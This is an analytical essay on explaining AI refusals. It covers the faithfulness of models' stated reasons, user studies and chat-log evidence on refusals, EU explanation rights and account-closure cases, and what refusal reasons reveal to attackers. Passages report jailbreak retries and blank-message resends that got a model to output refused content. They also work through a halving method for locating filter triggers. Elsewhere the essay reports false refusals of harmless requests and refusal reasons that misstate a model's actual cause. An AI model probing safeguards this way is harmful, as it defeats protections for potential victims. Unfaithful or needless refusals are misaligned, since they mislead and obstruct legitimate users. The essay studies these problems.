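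A harder question for a model is what would have to change for it to decide differently. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on this after they made simple predictions, such as whether a person of a given age and education earns more than $50,000. When asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, the models usually gave one that worked but was far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest such change, they usually gave one too small to reverse the prediction. On the income task, the share of suggestions that worked fell from 97% for the first request to 36% for the second.

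None of these tasks involved refusals, but a model needs this kind of self-knowledge to tell a user how to fix a request. If refusals work the same way, the administrator may get advice that doesn't help ("mention that it's your own network") or that means giving up much more of the request than necessary ("ask about password security in general").

The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They had other AI models predict the answers of 18 models, with and without the explanations, and measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

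gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' explanations of their own answers were also slightly more useful than explanations by other models that gave the same answer, which suggests that models have some access to their own reasons.

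However, 5–15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong, and the average gain was lowest, at 6%, on moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men because swerving would have killed four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, so the neutral-sounding principle had not decided the first case. Refusals that cite ethics are probably more like these dilemmas than like the medical predictions on which explanations did best, so the 6% figure is more relevant to them.

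A model's stated reason is sometimes wrong about the text it was given. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to choose among several candidates and say what was missing from the profile of one they had rejected. About 32% of the specific complaints named something that the profile in fact contained. A user can check a complaint like that more easily than a general appeal to safety.

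*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the usual tests of whether an explanation is faithful are poorly suited to language models, because the same model can give different answers, and different explanations, to the same input. A model might refuse a request today and accept the same request tomorrow. A faithful explanation of the refusal would then include chance as part of the reason, which models rarely mention.

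### What an unfaithful reason costs

An honest user who receives the wrong reason for a refusal will try to fix the wrong thing. If the assistant tells the administrator that it can't test passwords on devices that may not be hers, she will reply that they are hers, which may make another refusal more likely. If something in an uploaded file triggered the refusal, changing her message won't help. An appeal will probably fail too, because she will be arguing against a reason that played no part in the decision. A refusal without a reason would at least not have misled her about the cause.

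A wrong reason is likely to hinder the administrator more than an attacker. The administrator may give up after two or three attempts, while an attacker who expects to make hundreds loses very little by testing a false lead. This weakens the best argument for not worrying much about faithfulness, which is that wrong reasons mislead attackers too. A wrong reason may even help the attacker. If the assistant cites a harm and then complies with a reworded request that would cause the same harm, the attacker learns that the safeguard responds to wording and can use this on other requests.

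When a system doesn't know why a request failed, it can say so: "An automatic check stopped this, and I can't see what triggered it. It may have been something in your files." This tells an attacker almost nothing useful, and the administrator doesn't have to defend herself against an accusation the model invented.

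## How do people react to explained and unexplained refusals?

Researchers often ask whether explaining a refusal makes people trust an AI system more. "Trust" can mean several things here, and an explanation may improve one without improving the others. If the assistant tells the network administrator why it won't write the password test, she may be more satisfied with the reply, and she may understand what caused the refusal. She may also rely on the assistant more accurately, accepting its good answers and checking its doubtful ones. She may also finish her task of finding the devices still on factory passwords.

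The main user studies have measured satisfaction directly and correct reliance only indirectly. They have not tested whether people understood a refusal or finished a legitimate task after one.

### Satisfaction with safety refusals

People dislike bare refusals. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, compared a brief denial with three alternatives: giving a factual reason, steering the user towards something else, and stressing that the request was inappropriate. One study covered technical limits and another covered policy restrictions. Participants found the brief denial the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant, and they generally liked being steered elsewhere. The sample was small, about 105 people according to *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a later study of chat logs.

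Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a larger experiment on safety refusals. They gave each of 480 people in the US eight questions for a chatbot, such as "What methods are commonly used to prevent network intrusions?" Each question came with a motive to imagine. For that one, the participant was either an IT specialist protecting a company or someone planning to break in. The participant then read a reply that the researchers had prepared and rated it on several seven-point scales. Half of the replies answered in full, and the other half included one example of each of four refusal styles. The regression results imply these average ratings:

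| Style of reply | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.38 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 1.70 | 2.72 | 5.15 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 2.30 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Refusal with an offer of related help | 2.78 | 2.59 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Vague answer that never mentions refusing | 4.11 | 3.96 | 4.41 | 3.41 |

Adding a reason to a bare refusal raised satisfaction by about 0.8 points and perceived transparency by about twice as much, but satisfaction was still far below that for a full answer. Offering related help did about as well as giving a reason on satisfaction and slightly better on helpfulness. No participant saw a refusal designed to combine the two, so the experiment didn't test whether their benefits add up.

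Participants rated vague responses higher than the other ways of withholding an answer. Zheng and colleagues call this style partial compliance and recommend it to developers. It is a hidden refusal, because the response discusses the topic in general terms and gives no sign that anything is missing. Participants nevertheless rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal that openly gave its reason. This result doesn't carry over to OpenAI's safe completions, which should disclose that they leave something out. People might well like an openly partial answer as much as a vague one, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test that style.

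The experiment is also better evidence about false refusals than about correct ones, because its questions were designed to look harmless. Almost anyone would be annoyed by a chatbot that refused to answer a question such as "How do vaccines work?" The motive participants imagined had almost no effect on their satisfaction, but they were playing a part for a few minutes, and a real attacker might react quite differently.

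People also rate refusals poorly in ordinary use. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see two models' replies to the same prompt and pick the better one or declare a tie. Ordinary replies won 36% of the time. Refusals over a technical limit, such as no access to live prices, won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. When the other model gave an ordinary reply, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical refusals 4%.

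After Pasch controlled for the rival model's type of reply and for which models were competing, an ethical refusal lowered a model's win rate by about 37 percentage points, compared with 21 for a technical one. This suggests that the gap doesn't exist only because rival models more often answered the prompts that drew ethical refusals. Pasch suggests that users take ethical refusals as a judgment of their intentions. In the newer models that Li and colleagues tested, the reasons given for refusing were still mostly ethical.

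The data can't establish that the stated reason annoyed people, because Pasch's ethical category also includes refusals of ethically sensitive requests that give no reason, such as "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request" to a question about hacking. Many of the refusals may also have been unnecessary. OpenAI's moderation tool had not flagged 70% of the prompts that led to them, which included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time on flagged prompts and 7% on the rest, so users were a little more forgiving when a request was plainly sensitive.

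Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 percentage points higher. Pasch takes this as a sign that users appreciate reasons and alternatives. That may be true, but the same increase in length came with a gain of about 8 points across all replies, including those that weren't refusals, so people on the site seem to prefer long replies in general. The smaller effect of similarity to the prompt, 1.6 points, is probably better evidence that users like refusals that address what they asked.

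### When the AI refuses often

The most detailed experiment on explanations, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), concerns refusals for lack of knowledge. Each of the 599 participants, all in the US, saw 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with replies that the researchers had prepared. One group saw no refusals, and the others saw either two or four, with or without an explanation. In every group, half of the replies that gave an answer were true and half were false.

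An unexplained refusal read "I'm unable to answer that question," with minor variations. An explained one added that the AI couldn't find sufficient relevant information or had found conflicting information. These are the average satisfaction ratings for the refusals, on a five-point scale:

| Refusals among 18 replies | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
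| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The explanation clearly helped when refusals were rare. When they were more frequent, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The group that saw two explained refusals was still slightly less satisfied across all 18 replies than the group that saw none (3.21 versus 3.38).

The effect may have weakened because people tired of the repeated wording rather than because refusals were more frequent. People who saw two explained refusals read each of the two stock reasons once, while people who saw four read each twice. If the repetition was the cause, a system that gave a specific reason each time might keep more of the benefit, although users would still have more unanswered questions.

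Participants also preferred false answers to refusals, even though they could partly tell which answers were false. They rated true answers about 0.8 points more accurate than false ones. They were about 0.75 points more satisfied with true answers than with false ones, but about 1.9 points more satisfied with answers overall, true and false combined, than with refusals. Nahar and colleagues warn that training a model on such preferences may teach it to guess when it should answer "I don't know."

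These results may not fully carry over to safety refusals. When an AI declines because it lacks information, it isn't judging the person asking, and there is no attacker to guard against. The alternative to refusing in this experiment was often a false answer, whereas a safety refusal may withhold a correct and useful one. The finding about frequency probably transfers best, since anyone may lose patience after several refusals in a row. The four-refusal groups met refusals 22% of the time. In the competition data from Campbell and colleagues, models refused malware tasks more often than that, so people who do defensive security work could easily face the same problem.

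### Understanding the refusal

Zheng and colleagues asked participants how far a reply "seem[ed] transparent in its decision-making about what to disclose". This measures an impression, and someone can find a reply transparent without knowing what caused the refusal. The high score for vague answers suggests that this happens. People who received one may not have known that anything was missing.

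A test of whether people understand a refusal would need questions with right answers. Researchers could show people a refusal and several reworded versions of the request, then ask which versions the system would accept, much as Mayne, Kang and colleagues did with AI predictors. If the administrator could predict that the assistant would accept a script limited to a list of her own devices, she would have learned something useful from the explanation. She would have learned much less if she could only repeat that password testing is sensitive, even if she found the explanation considerate.

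### What people do after a refusal

Kireyev studied user behavior instead of ratings, using logs of conversations with 15 older models. The same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another, so Kireyev could compare what users did after a refusal and after an answer, adjusting for the prompt's content and apparent risk.

The logs gave precise results for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. The users were mostly enthusiasts and testers on research platforms, so the size of the drop may differ in a consumer product.

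Many of the users who stayed were still trying to get what they had asked for. Excluding blank messages, 58% of the messages sent after a refusal retried or rephrased the request. Another 20% used tactics associated with jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, compared with 6.5% of messages after an ordinary answer. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 41% of the messages after a refusal were blank. A blank message made the model respond again, and in a spot check it frequently produced the content it had just refused. A short stock refusal gives honest users little to work with, and it did not reliably stop these users.

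Kireyev also separated short refusals from long ones for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Short refusals reduced the chance of another message by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6. This fits the idea that explanations keep people engaged, but a long refusal may contain a reason, an alternative or just a longer apology. The model may also have written longer refusals for particular kinds of request.

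None of this shows who finished a legitimate task, since users who leave may have given up or found the answer elsewhere, and those who stay may keep rewording the request without success. Some sensible retries can make another refusal more likely, as Campbell and colleagues found with claims of authorization. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) reports a similar result for four small open models, which refused more harmless requests when the prompt began with a claim of professional authority. The effect was much weaker in German than in French, so an explanation that invites users to describe their role could help some and hinder others.

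Single replies are also a poor way to study how people react to refusals. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) treats refusals in mental-health support as experiences that develop over a conversation, and the same approach would suit technical work. Researchers could ask network administrators to audit a test network with an assistant that wrongly refuses one step, randomly vary the refusal message, and record how many complete the audit correctly and how long they take.

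### Can a pleasing explanation earn undeserved trust?

One objection to explaining refusals is that a considerate, well-written reason might make people trust a system more than it deserves. The experiment by Nahar and colleagues gives this objection some support. Its explanations were invented: the researchers assigned "insufficient information" and "conflicting information" to questions in rotation, and neither described anything that had happened inside a model. When refusals were rare, the explanations still made people more satisfied. Satisfaction with an explanation is therefore very weak evidence that the explanation is faithful.

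The same experiment found no sign that the extra goodwill extended to the system's other answers. Participants did not rate those answers as more accurate when the system refused some questions, whether or not it explained why. Higher ratings would have been unwarranted, since half of the answers were false in every group. The explanations also had no detectable effect on people's overall opinion of the system. These results suggest that a six-word explanation of why a system lacks knowledge creates little false confidence, but a fluent paragraph about keeping people safe might create more.

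The experiment can't show whether people would notice if refusals actually made a system more reliable. Participants with a strong preference for definite answers were worse at telling true answers from false ones, and they gave higher overall ratings to the system that never refused. A developer who followed their ratings would give a system that never refuses to some of the people least able to spot its mistakes.

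People may trust a system more when it hides what it leaves out than when it explains it. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 people versions of AI-written answers that originally contained some doubtful statements. Some versions highlighted the doubtful parts or the reliable ones. Others removed the doubtful parts, leaving a small mark, or replaced them with vaguer wording, such as "moving to another country in the 1950s" for "moving to Paris in 1950". People trusted the AI more when the doubtful parts were removed or made vaguer than when they could see them.

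Some of that trust was deserved, because removing errors makes an answer more accurate. A safety refusal removes content for a different reason, so the remaining answer may be less useful to an honest reader and no more reliable.

A developer who chose refusal messages by user ratings alone would therefore come to favour vague answers that conceal the refusal, and would have no reason to prefer true explanations to invented ones. Current training may partly counter the preference for vague answers. Zheng and colleagues tested six systems that score replies, five of them built for use in training, and found that the systems often ranked the vague style last among the ways of refusing. Ratings are still useful for choosing the more considerate of two honest messages that are equally accurate and safe.

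## Does a refused person have a claim to a reason?

User ratings show which refusal messages people prefer, but not what a company owes the people it refuses. An honest user may have a claim to a true reason even if she would be happier with an invented one. The best argument for such a claim concerns mistakes. It depends on contestability, which is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed. It has four steps:

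1. Systems sometimes refuse people by mistake.
2. The person affected often knows the facts that would correct the mistake.
3. Without a reason, she can't tell which of those facts matter.
4. Withholding reasons therefore preserves mistakes that she could have corrected.

Suppose the company behind the assistant closes the network administrator's account because her requests looked like preparation for a break-in. She was running a scheduled test of her employer's network and has the emails to prove it. If the company tells her only that she breached the usage policy, she won't know whether to send those emails, ask if someone stole her password, or find out what a colleague typed. If it cites "repeated requests for password-testing scripts in March", she will know to send the emails.

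The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that the user knows something the company doesn't. Nobody who asked Anthropic's Fable 5 "What is protein?" had special facts to offer, and Anthropic could find such mistakes by testing its own filter. In other cases the user knows the relevant fact but can't prove it, since anyone can claim to own a network. The argument works best when the user has evidence the company can check, such as the administrator's emails.

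A company can also look for mistakes without telling users anything, for example by having staff review a sample of closed accounts. But if it relies on appeals, withholding reasons will make it look more accurate than it is. Suppose it closes 1,000 accounts, 100 of them by mistake, and half of the users wrongly removed appeal. Perhaps 40 of those 50 could send the right evidence and recover their accounts if they were given a specific reason, and perhaps five could if they weren't. Without reasons, then, appeals would reverse 0.5% of the closures, although 10% were mistakes. These numbers are invented, but any company that judges its accuracy by successful appeals has this problem.

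*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski: "If one has a right to correction, one needs to see errors." The paper also cites an EU ruling about a police decision, in which the judges wanted people to know enough to decide whether going to court was worthwhile. A good reason can therefore also prevent appeals. If the notice showed the administrator that a typing error had pointed her script at another company's network, she might accept the closure and apologize.

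*The Right to Contest AI* (2021), by Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, compares ways to challenge companies' decisions, including US procedures for disputed credit card bills and copyright takedowns. Some of these laws set out each step of a challenge, while others state a general right and let companies design the procedure. A company that designs its own appeals has little reason to make them easy to win, so a general right to contest is much more useful if the law also specifies what the company must disclose.

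### Respect and accountability

Some arguments for giving reasons would hold even if systems never made mistakes. One is that giving a reason treats the refused person as someone who can judge it and reply. The psychologist Tom Tyler studied how people respond to such treatment in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), using interviews with about 1,600 Chicago residents, many of whom had dealt with the police or courts. Whether they saw the authorities as legitimate depended heavily on how fair they thought the procedures were, and less on whether they got what they wanted. This kind of fairness, which researchers call procedural justice, included a chance to state one's case, neutral decision-makers and respectful treatment.

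The comparison with AI companies is imperfect because the administrator can switch to another chatbot but not to another police force. A procedure can also feel fair without being fair. Nahar and colleagues found that even invented explanations can please people, so a company might win the goodwill Tyler describes without giving anyone a true reason. That would hardly count as respect, so if the claim to a reason is based on respect, the reason has to be true whether or not users can tell.

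Reasons also make companies accountable to outsiders. If a company tells people why it closed their accounts, journalists, regulators and consumer groups can compare the cases. They might find, for example, that it closes the accounts of security workers in one country for requests that it permits in another. BEUC argues that without such information people can't detect discrimination and companies escape proper scrutiny. But a company could provide much of this accountability by opening its records to an auditor, without telling the administrator anything. She would usually still need to know the reason herself to contest the decision.

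### What would have changed the decision

A reason can help someone contest a decision without describing how the system works. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed telling people what would have changed the decision. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000. She can check whether the bank had her income right, argue that it should have counted something else, or wait until she earns more.

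The idea has a simple mathematical form. Let *x* be the facts about the applicant, *f*(*x*) the system's decision, *y′* the decision she wanted, and *d*(*x*, *x′*) a measure of how far apart two sets of facts are. The explanation is the nearest set of facts *x′* that would have got her the loan:

minimize *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) = *y′*

The result depends on how the company measures distance. If ten extra years of age count as a small change, the explanation might be that she would have got the loan had she been ten years older, which may be true but is useless as advice.

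Written requests are harder to handle this way than loan applications because there is no obvious way to measure how far apart two sentences are. The nearest acceptable request might differ from the administrator's by one word. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues also found that models are poor at identifying the smallest change that would reverse their own decisions. A developer would therefore do better to run altered versions of the request through the system and see which ones pass.

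The explanation for a closed account would be about the past: "We would not have closed your account without the 14 requests sent on March 3." The administrator can't change what happened that day, but she can show that she was on holiday.

### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about a person that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, the person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

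Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi were among those who argued that it didn't. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that it does.

In that case, a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and provided a score. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, that score suggested very good credit, contradicting the rating the phone company had relied on. CK had won a final ruling in October 2019, but more than five years later the courts were still deciding what the agency had to tell her.

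The Court of Justice held that a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to someone's data. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain any difference between the real result and the one it had sent CK. This comes close to legally requiring that reasons be faithful, since a plausible account of how a system usually works would not be enough.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and a list of other scores the same rule produced over a year, so that CK could check the explanation. The Court of Justice, however, held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be sufficiently concise and intelligible, and suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough in a case like CK's.

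Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a company making this claim must give the protected information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country can't simply exempt trade secrets in advance, as Austrian law generally did. The ruling doesn't directly address a company's fear that an explanation would help attackers. But the GDPR also protects "the rights and freedoms of others", and a developer might argue that this includes the people an attacker would harm.

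Companies had already tried a similar argument in the Netherlands. Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's summary of the case, *April 2023*, nobody from Uber contacted the drivers personally or heard their side. Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated each case, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found no evidence that their review was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

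Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, argued that information about their fraud detection was a trade secret and could help people evade detection. The court found this secrecy disproportionate to the harm of unexplained automated dismissals, according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose barrister Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* reports that the companies' argument also failed for the "fraud probability scores" Ola kept on its drivers.

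These rulings are the closest precedent for an AI company that wants to withhold its reasons for closing an account. The court ordered Uber to let the drivers see the personal data behind its decisions, in a form that let them check whether the data were accurate and whether Uber had used them lawfully. A driver could then show that a suspicious journey was a genuine detour without learning what score would have avoided detection. The rulings don't require a company to publish every signal it uses to catch fraud.

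Even this much took further litigation. A Dutch court later found that Uber hadn't properly explained its decisions about two of the drivers. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, an account by ADCU, a drivers' union that helped bring the case.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, adds a right to an explanation when an organization uses a "high-risk" system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Many systems used in hiring, education and access to essential services count as high-risk. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets a person who thinks the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right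 covers decisions that a human makes with the help of AI. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

The right in Article 86 of the AI Act seems to be formally in force but to have almost nothing to apply to until December 2027. Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the Act has applied in general since August 2, 2026, and that Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But an amendment published in July delayed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), those rules will apply to the systems Article 86 covers from December 2, 2027. Many older systems may stay exempt for longer, because the amended text from the Council of the European Union (2026) generally covers systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after that date.

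### Objections to the claim

Even if nobody will reconsider the decision, a reason can help a refused person complain to a regulator or choose another product. The lack of an appeal is a serious problem for closed accounts, where the person can do little on her own. It matters less for a declined answer, because the user can edit her request and send it again, which works as a quick appeal to the same system. The Uber case also shows that an appeal does little good if the reviewer only approves what the software decided, and is even harder to win if the person doesn't know what to argue against.

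A company might prefer to explain the decision only to an independent reviewer. This keeps the reason from attackers who could use it, and the Court of Justice uses a similar procedure for trade secrets. The reviewer can check whether the system followed its rules and whether the stated reason is the actual one. But the reviewer doesn't know what the administrator was doing on March 3, and can't ask her a useful question without revealing something about the case.

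It would probably be best for the company to tell the administrator which activity it objected to, and to give only the reviewer the details of how it detected that activity. The Court of Justice allows this kind of split. A regulator or court can authorize partial disclosure, but protecting secrets shouldn't mean that the person is told nothing. This arrangement would be far too slow and expensive for ordinary chatbot refusals, so it makes sense only for decisions with serious consequences.

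The hardest objection to answer is that a chatbot's refusal is too minor to create any claim. If an assistant won't help with a birthday poem, the user has lost a minute and can write it herself. But some small decisions have larger effects. CK's contract would have cost €10 a month, but the same credit rating could have affected her elsewhere. A driver who is suspended for a week may be unable to pay the rent. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber partly over temporary suspensions that Uber described as usually brief, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber*.

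A single declined answer rarely has effects like these, so most refusals give users only a weak claim to a reason. A weak claim can still be worth meeting when doing so is easy, and a one-sentence explanation puts almost no burden on the developer unless it helps an attacker. If it does, the attacker's gain may well outweigh the user's claim. When the person stands to lose her livelihood, the company needs a much better reason for silence.

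### A declined answer and a closed account

The administrator's two problems illustrate how far the claim varies:

| | The assistant declines the password test | The company closes her account |
|---|---|---|
| What she loses | Some time, and perhaps the script | Her saved work and every use of the assistant |
| What she can do without help | Edit the request or use other software | Open an account with another company |
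| Whether GDPR Article 22 applies | Probably not, because the effect is small | Possibly, if no human properly reviewed the closure and she depends on the account |
| What she needs to know | Which part to change | What activity led to the closure, when it happened and how to appeal |

When the AI declines to answer, the company has done enough if it tells her that the scan is fine and the password test isn't. She has a stronger claim to a reason if the same refusal keeps interrupting her work, or if she needs the answer urgently and can't get it elsewhere.

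Whether Article 22 covers the closure depends largely on facts she may not know. A company can avoid the article by having staff properly review each closure. That would be good for her, but she can't easily tell a proper review from a symbolic one. If the account belongs to her employer, the employer can't rely on the GDPR, because it protects people, not companies. Article 86 of the AI Act probably won't help, since a general-purpose chatbot that closes a customer's account doesn't clearly fit any high-risk category. The EU's Digital Services Act has separate rules on explaining account suspensions, but they were written for online platforms and hosting services.

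The main AI companies offer appeals. Under OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use, people who thought the company had closed their account by mistake could appeal through its support team. Anthropic has an appeal form for disabled accounts, and Google lets people ask it to restore a disabled Google Account, which they also use for Gemini. These appeals don't help much if the notice cites only a general breach of policy. The administrator would have to defend everything she had typed, and might draw attention to something the company hadn't objected to.

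A notice could give her a fair chance without explaining how the company detects attackers: "We closed this account because of requests between March 3 and March 5 for scripts that test passwords on many devices. If you had permission to test those devices, reply with evidence from their owner." An intruder would learn that the company had noticed the requests, but the closure had already made that fairly obvious. He could forge a letter from the owner, but the company could call the owner to check.

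## What does a reason tell an attacker?

A notice about a closed account gives an attacker little to work with, because he has already lost the account. A refusal in the middle of a conversation is more useful to him, since he can change his request and try again within seconds. The harm in giving a reason comes from what he learns from it beyond the fact that the attempt failed. A small invented example lets us count that extra information.

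### Three triggers among 64 features

Suppose a filter checks every message for 64 features, such as particular words, commands or file types. Three of them are triggers, and the filter blocks any message that contains at least one. An attacker knows the 64 features and knows that three are triggers, but not which three. The number of possible sets is

(64 × 63 × 62) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 41,664

With bare refusals, each attempt has two possible outcomes, so 15 attempts can tell apart at most 2¹⁵, or 32,768, sets. There are 41,664 possible sets, so the attacker needs at least 16 attempts to be sure of all three triggers. He can come close to that by sending half of the features, seeing whether the filter blocks them, and repeatedly halving whichever group must contain a trigger. This finds one trigger in six attempts and all three in at most 18.

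If each refusal names a trigger, the attacker needs only three attempts. He sends all 64 features, removes the one the refusal names, and repeats.

Suppose the network administrator sends a long message that contains most of the 64 features but only one trigger, which she included by accident. She needs about six attempts to find it by halving, but only one if the refusal names it.

A developer could also choose something in between. Suppose the features fall into eight topics of eight features each, and a refusal names only the topic:

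| What the refusal names | Attempts to find all three triggers by halving | Attempts to fix a message with one trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 at most | About 6 |
| The topic | 12 at most | About 3 |
| The trigger | 3 | 1 |

Naming the topic halves the administrator's work but reduces the attacker's by only a third. A refusal that gives the general reason for declining, but not what in the request triggered it, is roughly equivalent to naming the topic.

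The numbers probably make bare refusals look better than they are, for two reasons. First, an attacker who wants to get a single message through doesn't need to find all three triggers. His task is the same as the administrator's, so a bare refusal adds about five attempts rather than 13 or more. Second, the administrator is unlikely to cut her message in half and test each part. She will reword whatever she thinks looked suspicious and may never find the trigger, while the attacker can write a program to do the halving.

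### The price of an attempt

If a program sends the attacker's messages at one cent each, his 13 extra attempts cost him 13 cents. If each attempt takes the administrator two minutes, her five extra attempts take ten minutes. In this case, withholding the reason barely slows him and wastes much more of her time. If every attempt required a new account that cost him $5 to set up, he would pay an extra $65, and withholding the reason would start to look worthwhile.

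Limits on attempts matter even more. Suppose the company allows five attempts a day. With five bare refusals or acceptances, the attacker can distinguish at most 32 of the 41,664 sets, so his chance of identifying the right one that day is at most about one in 1,300. If refusals name triggers, he needs only three attempts. But the limit also stops the administrator before her sixth attempt, and the attacker can get around it by opening four accounts. A developer who combines strict limits with bare refusals may therefore lock out honest users more reliably than attackers.

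A reason also reveals less when the attacker can find the same information elsewhere. If a help page or forum post narrows the 64 features to eight suspects, only 56 sets remain, and six attempts could be enough. OpenAI's public advice to leave out unnecessary exploit details already narrows the search a little.

Attackers can also share what they find, while each honest user usually starts from nothing. If 1,000 honest users trip the filter, silence leads them to make about 5,000 extra attempts in total. The attackers make only 13 between them if the first one publishes the triggers. A developer therefore can't judge silence by how much it slows the first attacker. Silence may still be justified, because one successful attack could do far more harm than thousands of wasted minutes.

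### An error message that leaked secrets

Cryptographers learned in 2002 how much an attacker can extract from yes-or-no answers. In *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding*, Vaudenay examined a common way of encrypting messages in fixed-size blocks. A message rarely fills its last block exactly, so the sender fills the gap with padding in a set pattern. The receiver decrypts the message, checks the padding, and often reports an error if the pattern is wrong.

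An attacker who had intercepted an encrypted message could send altered copies to the receiver and note which ones caused the error. He learned a little about one byte from each response, so he could decrypt a block one byte at a time. An eight-byte block has about 18 billion billion possible values, but Vaudenay's method needed only about 1,024 attempts on average and did not require finding the key.

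The damage depended on what the receiver did after a padding error. TLS, which protects web traffic, ended the session, so an attacker could send very few queries before having to start again. The version for mobile phones often sent a warning and kept the session open, because starting a new one was demanding for the phones of the time, and this let the attacker keep sending queries.

With a vaguer error message, the receiver's response time could still reveal which check had failed. In 2003, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, began running its authenticity check even after the padding check failed, so that both kinds of failure took nearly the same time.

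Vaudenay's remedy was to check a message's authenticity before its padding. An attacker's altered copies would then all fail the first check, revealing nothing about the padding. Black and Urtubia (2002), in *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes*, also argued for combining encryption with authentication. An AI company could similarly give detailed reasons only to users whose identity and work it has already checked.

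### Proxy and substantive criteria

The 64-feature example assumes that an attacker can remove a trigger and still get what he wants, which is true of only some triggers. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) defines gaming as changing a system's estimate of something without changing the thing itself. If a health insurer rewards customers for the steps their fitness trackers record, a customer can raise his count by exercising, which makes him healthier, or by putting the tracker on his dog, which does not.

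A proxy criterion is a test that people can pass by changing appearances while the harm stays the same, so naming one helps them evade the rule. If the criterion is substantive, people can pass only by removing the harm, and what they learn from hearing it is mostly that they need to stop doing the harmful thing.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives two examples. The number of books in a home predicts success at school, but parents who learn that a school counts books can buy books without reading them. A spammer who learns that a filter checks for links to malware can remove the link, but the message then no longer serves his purpose.

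Here are four reasons the assistant could give for refusing the password test:

| Reason given | What an intruder would change | What happens to the harm |
|---|---|---|
| "Your message contains the word 'payload'." | One word | Nothing |
| "You haven't said that the network is yours." | He adds a false sentence | Nothing |
| "The script would try every device it finds." | He supplies a list of someone else's devices | It falls a little, because he has to find the devices first |
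| "The script would guess passwords." | He gives up the password guessing | The script no longer does it |

The third row shows that the difference is a matter of degree. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) describe a drug smuggler who learns that last-minute tickets bought with cash arouse suspicion. He can book two weeks ahead by credit card instead, but this leaves a record and may not suit his trade. The criterion is still a proxy, but evading it has drawbacks for him.

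The ground for a refusal is substantive more often than the trigger is, which is one argument for giving the ground and withholding the trigger. Exceptions include the roommate advertisement in OpenAI's Model Spec, where the trigger was itself the harm.

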